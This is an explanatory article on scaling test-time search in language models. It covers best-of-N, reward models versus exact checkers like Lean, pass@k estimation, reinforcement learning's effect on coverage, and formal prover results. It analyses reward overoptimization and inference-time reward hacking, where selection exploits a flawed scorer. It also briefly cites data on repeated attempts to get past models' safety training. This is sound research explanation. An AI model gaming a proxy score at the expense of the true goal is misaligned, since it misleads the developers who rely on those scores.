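# How success changes with more search under exact checkers and learned reward models

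## Drawing many candidates and keeping one

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to search among these answers is best-of-N, which draws N candidates (answers, proofs or programs), scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator is the model that produces the candidates, and the scorer is whatever ranks, accepts or rejects them.

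Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the method to grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second network on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For each new problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

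Increasing N, the number of candidates, is appealing because it requires no retraining. But the answers keep improving only if the generator sometimes produces a correct one and the scorer picks it out.

Best-of-N scores only finished answers, whereas tree search starts scoring before an answer is finished. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of tree search, including beam search. In beam search, the generator writes N possible first steps of a solution, the scorer rates each step, and the program keeps the best N/M of them. The generator then writes M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. Because beam search selects at every step, it applies more selection than best-of-N at the same N, which gives the scorer's mistakes more chances to affect the result.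 N alone therefore does not measure how strongly a search depends on its scorer. On the easier problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, the paper found that beam search got worse as the budget grew to 256 answers, while best-of-N, in a variant that adds up the scores of matching answers, did not.

Both methods leave the generator unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning against a score alters its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the change persists for every later question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran best-of-N and reinforcement learning against the same kind of learned scorer. Reinforcement learning moved the generator's outputs much further from where they began, as measured by KL divergence. This is to be expected because best-of-N can return only what the generator would have written anyway in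 N tries, while training can lead it to write things it would practically never have written.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that can both search and train after someone has posed a problem. AlphaProof searches a tree of proof steps. If even a long search fails, it also generates variants of the problem and trains on them, then uses the updated network to guide its next attempts. A gain that a developer credits to "more compute at inference" may therefore come partly from training.

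### Exact checkers, imperfect verifiers and reward models

An exact checker is a program that accepts a candidate only if it has the stated property. For example, a few lines of code can check that every row, column and box of a completed sudoku contains the digits 1 to 9, and they will reject every faulty grid no matter how many are submitted. Similarly, Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if it is a valid construction from the axioms and definitions in use.

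Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the kernel will still accept valid proofs of the wrong statement.

An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong candidates or rejects some right ones. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, can make both mistakes. A sorting function that crashes only on an empty list will pass any tests that don't include one. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts is called a false positive. Rejecting a right candidate is also common. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a programming-contest dataset's tests on the solutions it lists as correct, and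 for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed.

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict human preference or correctness. For example, a company shows people pairs of chatbot replies, records which reply each person prefers, and trains a network to predict the choice. The network can then score replies that nobody has read. The "verifier" of Cobbe and colleagues is also a reward model, despite its name, because it is a trained network that estimates correctness. Unlike a checker that only accepts or rejects, a reward model usually gives a graded score. Best-of-N therefore keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so scoring errors at the top of the ranking do more harm than errors elsewhere.

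### Proxy score, true score and overoptimization

The proxy score is the one used to select a candidate. The true score measures the quality that selection should improve, such as whether a proof is valid, a program works, or a reply helps. Overoptimization is a fall in the true score as selection raises the proxy score further. Gao and colleagues use the word for the harm from optimizing too much against a learned model of what people want.

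Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the proxy score improves on fresh examples too, but the proxy measures something slightly different from the intended goal.

If the stated property is exactly what the user wants, an exact checker's proxy score equals the true score, and no amount of selection can make them differ. This is why exact checking is said to remove overoptimization. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which the mistranslated theorem does not meet.

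### An invented example

Suppose that 10% of a generator's candidates are correct, and that a reward model scores each correct one 0.8. One candidate in 1,000 is wrong but scores 0.9. The rest are wrong and score 0.3.

Best-of-N keeps a right answer when the N draws include at least one right candidate and no attractive wrong one. The chance of drawing no attractive wrong candidate is 0.999^N. Subtracting the 0.899^N chance that every draw is an ordinary wrong answer gives a success probability of 0.999^N − 0.899^N. With an exact checker instead of the reward model, one right candidate is enough, so the success probability is 1 − 0.9^N.

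| N | Right answer kept, reward model | Average score of the kept answer | Right answer kept, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 | 10% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 0.63 | 65.1% |
| 44 | 94.8% | 0.80 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.81 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.86 | practically 100% |
| 5,000 | under 1% | 0.90 | practically 100% |

With the reward model, success peaks near N = 44. By then the draws almost certainly include a right answer, and about the only change a further draw can make is to add a wrong answer that scores higher. At roughly N = 2,300, the chance of success is back to 10%, the same as with a single draw. The average score never falls as N grows, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress throughout the table.

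By ordinary standards, this reward model is excellent. It ranks a randomly chosen right candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one in 899 cases out of 900. A small trial would not reveal the weakness either, because at N = 10 the success rates with the reward model and the exact checker differ by less than one percentage point.

Scores can contain errors without causing this decline, as long as no wrong answer outscores a right one. If the attractive wrong answers scored 0.7 instead of 0.9, they would never beat a right one, and the chance of success would be 1 − 0.9^N, exactly as with the checker. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N loses nothing. Real scores are spread out rather than bunched at three values. *Tail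 Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the general problem with two score distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. At large N, the upper ends of these distributions determine the outcome.

### Flattening is not falling

If the attractive wrong answers instead score 0.8, the same as the right ones, and the program breaks ties at random, success climbs to 100/101, about 99%, and stays there however many candidates are drawn. If attractive wrong answers were as common as right ones, success would level off at 50%. Imperfect verifiers that only accept or reject tend to behave this way because all accepted candidates tie. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for such verifiers in which success is almost as high as the rate of accepting right answers allows when the budget is small, and reaches a ceiling when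 it is large.

Drawing more candidates after a curve flattens wastes money but doesn't make the answers worse, so a plateau of this kind is not overoptimization. In overoptimization, answer quality peaks and then falls as N grows, so a smaller N would have given better answers for less money.

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems from MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the draws (the coverage, or pass@k) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they used majority voting or a reward model to choose among the draws, the largest improvement in success rate over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Gains on some problems may cancel losses on others in these averages, but taken at face value, they show that success with these selection methods levelled off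 and did not decline.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve: the true score may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper also states a theorem that, for best-of-N and some other methods, the curve turns at most once for any bounded true score. This seems too strong. The theorem holds for best-of-N if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. But the curve in the invented example turns twice if we add a fourth kind of candidate that is right, makes up one in 10,000 candidates, and has a score of 0.95. Success then peaks near 95%, falls to about 28% around N = 2,400, and passes 99% by N = 50,000. A measured decline is therefore good evidence about the range of N tested, but weaker evidence about what happens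 beyond it.

On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school math problems, researchers have found both a plateau and a decline in accuracy as the number of draws grows. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at around 100 draws. Cobbe and colleagues found that it rose up to 400 draws and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that their verifier rated highly, as in the invented example. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another reward model and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test problems. For all three generators, accuracy peaked and then fell while the average reward score kept rising.

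Curves for the same type of problem can differ in shape depending on the scorer. We need to know which real scorers keep success rising, as the exact checker does in the example, which let it level off, and which make it fall. Each answer must state the range of N it covers, because the invented reward model looks as good as an exact checker at ten draws but is nearly useless at five thousand.

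## Measuring how often a correct answer appears among the samples

Coverage is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. (The k in pass@k is the same as the N in best-of-N.) It is an upper limit on the success rate of any selector that returns one of the samples, such as a proof checker, a reward model or a majority vote, because the selector cannot return a correct answer if every sample is wrong. An exact checker for the property the user wants reaches this limit. Other selectors usually fall below it, and the gap is the share of problems on which they choose a wrong answer when a correct one is available.

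The limit applies only when choosing among finished samples from a fixed generator. A program that combines parts of several samples may produce a correct answer that none of them contained. AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem, which changes the generator.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct sample. Each problem then contributes a single yes or no, which makes the result noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, drew more samples than they needed: n = 200 per problem, for values of k up to 100. They counted the correct samples, c, computed

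pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, and averaged the results over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Because the samples are independent, any such group is as good as k fresh draws. The formula amounts to running the obvious experiment on every possible group and averaging the outcomes, which is why its expected value is exactly the true pass@k.

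Suppose that 2 of 10 samples are correct and we want to estimate pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 include neither correct one, so the estimator gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. This result is lower because the formula in effect draws from the ten stored samples with replacement. Five such draws include only about 4.1 different samples on average, so they have fewer chances to include a correct one.

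One batch can't show which estimate is more accurate. If the true success rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 0.672, which is what the shortcut returned. But the number of correct samples varies between batches of ten, and an unlucky batch lowers the shortcut's estimate by more than an equally lucky batch raises it. Averaged over all such batches, the shortcut gives 0.594, while the estimator gives the true value of 0.672.

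Neither formula is very informative about problems that the generator almost never solves. The estimator needs k to be no larger than n, and it returns zero whenever c is zero. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a set of 200 samples will contain no correct answer about 82% of the time.

### The Codex results

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, which was trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% and 77.5% respectively. Current models are far stronger, but these results showed that repeated sampling could more than double the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

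The 100-sample figures rely on the unit tests to select a correct sample. Chen and colleagues also tried selecting without the tests, by returning the sample to which the generator gave the highest average log-probability per token. Codex-S then solved 44.5% of the problems, 6.8 percentage points more than with a single sample, whereas selecting with the tests gained 39.8 points. Selecting by total log-probability instead could do slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

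Coverage also depends on the generator's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes individual samples worse but makes a large set more varied and so more likely to include a success. Coverage depends on what counts as correct, too. On HumanEval, a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, so the figures include any faulty programs that about eight tests fail to catch.

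### How coverage grows

Single-sample success rates vary widely from problem to problem. Three example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples would include at least one correct answer about 84% of the time for the 0.17 problem and about 5% of the time for the 0.005 problem.

If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. The failure rate on any one problem therefore falls exponentially with the number of tries. At p = 0.01, every 69 additional tries halve the probability that all of them have failed.

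The average over many problems behaves differently. For example, a benchmark might have three equally common types of problem, with success rates of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001.

| Samples per problem | Coverage at 0.5 | Coverage at 0.01 | Coverage at 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
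| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds between 12 and 20 points to the average success rate. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for the number of samples, this would look like steady progress, although no single problem improves that way. The early gains come from the easy problems, and the later gains come from each harder type in turn. Because there are only three types, only the hardest still has room to improve past 10,000 samples, and the average failure rate then falls exponentially along with that type's. Slow growth can continue only if the benchmark includes even harder problems.

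In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out what mixture of problems is needed to produce a power law that Brown and colleagues had reported. Under this law, the negative logarithm of average coverage falls roughly as a·k^(−b), where k is the number of samples. When coverage is high, its negative logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so halving the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many if b = 1 and about ten times as many if b = 0.3.

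The derivation starts from the density f(p) of problems with success rate p. The average failure rate after k samples is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to zero except where p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp) and substituting u = kp turns the integral into C·k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u), which is the gamma function Γ(b). The average failure rate is therefore about C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), which is a power law in k even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 99 samples per problem give a failure rate of 1%.

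Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions: if average coverage follows a power law with exponent b, the density of success rates must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore describes how a particular generator's success rates are distributed across a benchmark's hardest problems, and there is no reason to expect the same exponent on another benchmark. The derivation also assumes that every problem has a nonzero success rate. If the generator can never solve a tenth of the problems, coverage levels off at 90%.

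The data were samples that the Pythia family of open models had produced for 128 problems from MATH. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of samples, as the formula predicts, while the average across problems followed a power law. The distributions of single-sample success rates had the concentration near zero that the power law requires. A second data set, which recorded repeated attempts to get past the safety training of several models, fitted the same account. The account also explains the one exception to the power law, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Attempts against that model succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

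### Forecasting coverage at larger budgets

Predicting the result of 10,000 samples per problem from only 100 could help someone decide whether to pay for the larger run. The usual method is to compute pass@k at several small values of k, plot the negative logarithm of average pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, and extend the straight line fitted to those points. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems and use it to calculate pass@k for any k.

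With n samples per problem, success rates below about 1/n cannot be measured reliably. Most problems in that range show no successes, so the samples cannot distinguish between them. The method still uses the number of problems with no successes. It fits a flexible family of curves, such as a rescaled Beta distribution, by dividing the curve into steps of 1/n and finding the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. The fitted curve then has about the right share of problems below 1/n, and its shape determines how their success rates are spread within that range.

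With all the samples, this method and the straight-line fit gave similar exponents for the Pythia models. To compare them on smaller budgets, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known exponent and gave both methods only part of it. The new method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, or equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to reach the same error.

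Artificial data drawn from a smooth distribution are a favorable test, though, because a forecast past n samples depends on problems that have not yet produced a success. Suppose the hardest type in the three-type example had a success rate of zero instead of 0.0001. Average coverage at 100 samples would be 54.5% instead of 54.8%, a difference too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. At 10,000 samples it would be 67% instead of 88%. A fitted curve assumes a pattern of success rates for the unsolved problems, and the only way to test that assumption is to run a modest trial on those problems at the larger budget.

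### Does reinforcement learning widen coverage?

A developer can use computation to train the generator instead of sampling from it more often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the generator on outputs scored automatically, either against a known answer or with unit tests. This training reliably raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also enlarges the set of problems a model can solve in many tries.

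"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. As one training run progressed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

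Such a crossover is unsurprising given how coverage is calculated. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and half have 0.01, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.002, pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 40.1%, but pass@100 falls from 82% to 59%. The drop comes from the hard half, since 100 samples almost always include a correct answer to the easier problems both before and after training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes the crossover for an idealized training rule and likewise finds that the hardest prompts determine coverage at large k.

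The training method helps explain why training can reduce success on hard problems. In a common version, the program samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer by how far its score exceeds the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in the group fails, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With groups of eight, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 contributes nothing 92% of the time. Updates from easier problems still change the generator and can make its rare successes on hard ones rarer.

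Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that the trained models' reasoning stays within what the base model could already produce. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that comparison used only two problems. Loss of variety did not fully explain the gap, which remained when they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise coverage at every k they tested.

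They also applied six reinforcement learning algorithms to the same problems, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Training had converted only part of the base model's coverage into first-sample accuracy. This gap may matter more than the crossover to someone with an exact checker, who would have solved many more problems by checking 256 answers from the untrained model than by taking one answer from the trained model.

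### Lucky guesses

Coverage gives full credit for a right final answer, however the generator reached it. This inflates coverage on questions with short answers, and the inflation grows with k. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question will include the right answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a generator that guessed at random would reach 64% coverage at k = 1,024.

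Coverage from lucky guesses is of little use to a search. Picking out a lucky guess requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key has no need to search. Without it, a correct guess looks like a wrong one. Coverage is still a valid upper limit on a selector's success rate, but no real selector could get near it. Formal proofs do not have this problem, because the proof is itself the answer, and a program that must pass many tests is also very hard to guess.

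Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models appear to catch up with trained models because of lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its written reasoning are right. They used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge each solution several times, and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples.

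Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On hard AIME 2024 problems, they found one for five of six for the base model, after setting aside one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. The base model also overtook the trained model with enough samples in programming, where guessing hardly helps.

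The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A handful of sound solutions on a dozen AIME problems shows that a base model can sometimes reason its way to a hard answer, but not how much of the model's coverage at k = 1,024 comes from guesses. The stricter measure addresses that question, but it relies on a model to judge the reasoning. If that judge rejected rough but valid reasoning, the trained model's lead would look larger than it is. The lead was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the base model already solved the problems within a few tries, and on Minerva training brought no improvement even by the stricter measure. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base model's catching up on AIME, but they cannot explain the programming results.

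### Later evidence on training

Results since then are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a run on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the decline amounts to one problem. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary reinforcement learning left average pass@256 almost unchanged, at 0.5 points below the base models.

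They also tested a curriculum designed to restore the missing training signal. It used 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of what a model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Because training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, this does not show that reinforcement learning alone widens coverage.

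*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a cleaner counterexample. Its 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Reinforcement learning started from a version already trained on worked examples and raised coverage at every k up to 256. At k = 256, the final model solved 33 problems that the starting version had not, and missed only one that the starting version had solved.

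| Source | Training | k | Change in coverage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Minerva, 32B model | Reinforcement learning | 128 | about −9 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Reinforcement learning | 64 | −3.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, average | Reinforcement learning | 256 | −0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, average | Curriculum with a teacher's solutions | 256 | +9.8 |
| *AuXSpec* | Reinforcement learning | 256 | +10.6 |

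The *AuXSpec* result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning never raises coverage at large k, but it does not prove that the model learned to do something it could not do before. Training may have turned extremely rare successes into common ones, since a problem with a success rate of 0.0005 goes unsolved in 256 tries 88% of the time. The gap between the two versions was also narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256. The distinction makes no difference to a user who can draw only 256 samples, but it matters for claims about what training can ultimately achieve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes that question as debated.

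Token limits complicate all such comparisons, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, which already reasoned at length before answering. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from how often the model finished in time. When the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often on problems it could sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. With only eight tries, a problem can easily look newly solvable by chance, and coverage at hundreds of samples can't be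 measured.

### Coverage is not reliability

Yang most often found improvement in how regularly a model gets a problem right, which hardly affects coverage. A model with a 90% success rate on a question will be right at least once in four tries 99.99% of the time, but right in all four only 66% of the time. As the number of tries, k, grows, the chance of at least one correct answer rises while the chance that every answer is correct falls. Researchers write the second measure as pass^k, which is easily confused with pass@k, the notation for the first.

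*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% on the family version of pass@4. The same five averaged 85.8% on a measure that required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

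Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. They do show that a model can have perfect coverage and still make frequent errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and nobody has an exact checker for counting mugs in an arbitrary photograph. A user with such a question cannot turn 100% coverage into a right answer by drawing more samples. With a formal proof, the checker would discard the failures, so the same inconsistency would only require some extra computation.

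Rewording a question, like resampling it, can show that a model answers it correctly only some of the time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a "reliability gap" as the difference between the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in all of them.

Coverage can also hide most of the difference between two models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on finding the root cause of software failures. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. But the share solved in some runs and missed in others was 32% to 36% for Luna, compared with 7% or 8% for Sol.

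## Searching against proof checkers and exact programs

Suppose a program draws candidates one after another and returns the first one that an exact checker accepts. It succeeds within N draws if at least one of the first N candidates is correct. Those N candidates are also among the first N + 1, so every run that succeeds within N draws succeeds within N + 1 as well. The chance of success therefore cannot fall as N grows. Its rise at each step is

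P(success within N + 1) − P(success within N) = P(the first N candidates are wrong and the next one is right),

and a probability is never negative.

The argument does not assume that the candidates are independent, so dependence between them cannot make success fall as more are drawn. Success would stay at the single-sample rate if every candidate were a copy of the first. It might rise faster than with independent draws if the generator received the checker's error messages before each new attempt.

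Numerical objectives work the same way. If a program computes a score f(x) exactly for each candidate x and keeps the candidate with the highest score, the best score never falls as the search continues, because a new candidate replaces the current best only if it scores higher. But with a reward model, one more candidate can turn a success into a failure, as in the invented example.

### What is true by definition

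When a checker tests exactly the property the user wants, the proxy score is the true score, so exact checking removes overoptimization by definition. A Lean prover's rising success curve is therefore not evidence for this claim, because the curve could not have fallen in any experiment that met the conditions.

The guarantee covers only the property that the checker tests. Lean accepts any valid proof, even one that no human can follow. The guarantee also requires the larger search to extend the smaller one rather than replace it. A wider beam search, for example, generates more first steps and ranks them all together, so high-scoring new steps can displace one that the narrower search would have kept and turned into a proof. The wider search can then fail to prove a theorem that the narrower one proves, even though Lean checks every finished proof. Keeping the accepted proofs from both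 searches restores the guarantee.

The proof sets no minimum on how fast success rises with more draws, so the speed has to be measured. Success could stay flat for a million draws without contradicting the proof.

### Success curves for formal provers

Most published curves for Lean provers come from two benchmarks. miniF2F contains 488 formal statements, mostly of high-school competition problems, and researchers usually report results on its 244-statement test set. PutnamBench contains formal versions of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and its Lean collection has grown from 644 to 672 problems.

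*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models that write a whole proof in one go for Lean to check. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems for which Lean accepted at least one proof.

| Prover and size in parameters | 1 sample | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
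| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | – | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The largest DeepSeek model gained 20.5 points from its first 32 samples but only 6.5 more when the samples increased 256-fold, to 8,192. The same increase let the larger Goedel model solve about ten more problems, going from 215 to 225, with no gain from the final doubling from 4,096 to 8,192 samples.

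Extra samples helped more on PutnamBench, where many problems still had low but nonzero success rates. The largest DeepSeek model solved 22 problems with 32 samples per problem, 33 with 128, and 49 with 1,024, although Lin and colleagues list 47 instead of 49. When it could revise its proofs, the larger Goedel model solved 57 problems with 32 samples per problem and 86 with 184.

Improving the generator has raised success rates more than drawing extra samples has. The first DeepSeek prover, described in *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), needed 65,536 attempts per problem to reach 50.0% on miniF2F. Eleven months later, its successor solved 61.9% with one attempt per problem, though on a slightly corrected version of the benchmark.

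On the January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the number of samples predicts success only weakly across different systems.

| System | Budget per problem | Solved, of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 3,200 samples | 8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 samples | 86 |
| Hilbert | 1,840 samples on average | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an H20 chip | 581 |
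| Aleph Prover | up to $100 | 500 |
| Aleph Prover | up to $400 | 637 |
| Aleph Prover | up to $1,400 | 668 |

The three Aleph rows show the same system at different spending limits. Raising the limit from $100 to $400 added 137 solved problems, and raising it to $1,400 added 31 more, when only 35 remained unsolved. Average spending at the three limits was $23, $54 and $68. It stayed far below the limits presumably because most problems need little work and a search can stop once Lean accepts a proof. A reward model provides no such stopping point, because a high score does not show that the answer is right.

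*Numina Fuse* (2026) lists leaderboard entries for five systems that had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September 2026. PutnamBench can therefore no longer show whether the strongest provers benefit from more search, though it can still show how few resources they need to reach a full score.

### What slows the gains

Low success rates are the most obvious limit. If the generator solves a problem once in a million tries, finding a solution takes a million tries on average. An exact checker will accept a correct proof when the generator produces one, but it doesn't reduce the number of tries needed.

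Breaking a proof into parts can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the generator proves each one in a tenth of its attempts. It would prove all five together only once in 100,000 attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the program can keep the ones that pass and retry the rest, which takes about 50 attempts in total. But a person or program must first find a set of lemmas that are true and together imply the theorem.

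*Hilbert* (2025) describes a system in which a general-purpose model reasons in ordinary language and splits a theorem into smaller ones, which a specialized prover then attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and the larger Goedel model as the prover, Hilbert solved all but two of the miniF2F test problems (99.2%). The same Goedel model had levelled off at 92.2% when it sampled whole proofs alone. Most of the remaining problems could be solved with a different search, so the plateau reflected the method and the generator.

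More search also helps less when the attempts are similar, since a hundred proofs that share one mistaken idea are worth little more than one. Lin and colleagues found that late in training, their models became better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in 32, because the outputs had become less varied. To recover some of the variety, they averaged the trained model's weights with those of the model they had started from.

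Lean's error messages can also help the generator avoid repeating its last mistake. Lin and colleagues let the larger Goedel model use these messages to revise each failed proof up to five times. With 32 starting attempts per problem, it solved 92.7% of miniF2F on average, slightly more than the 92.2% it reached with 8,192 separate attempts. The revising version writes at most 192 proofs per problem but needs much longer inputs. Removing the error messages markedly lowered its success rate, so the gain did not come just from trying again.

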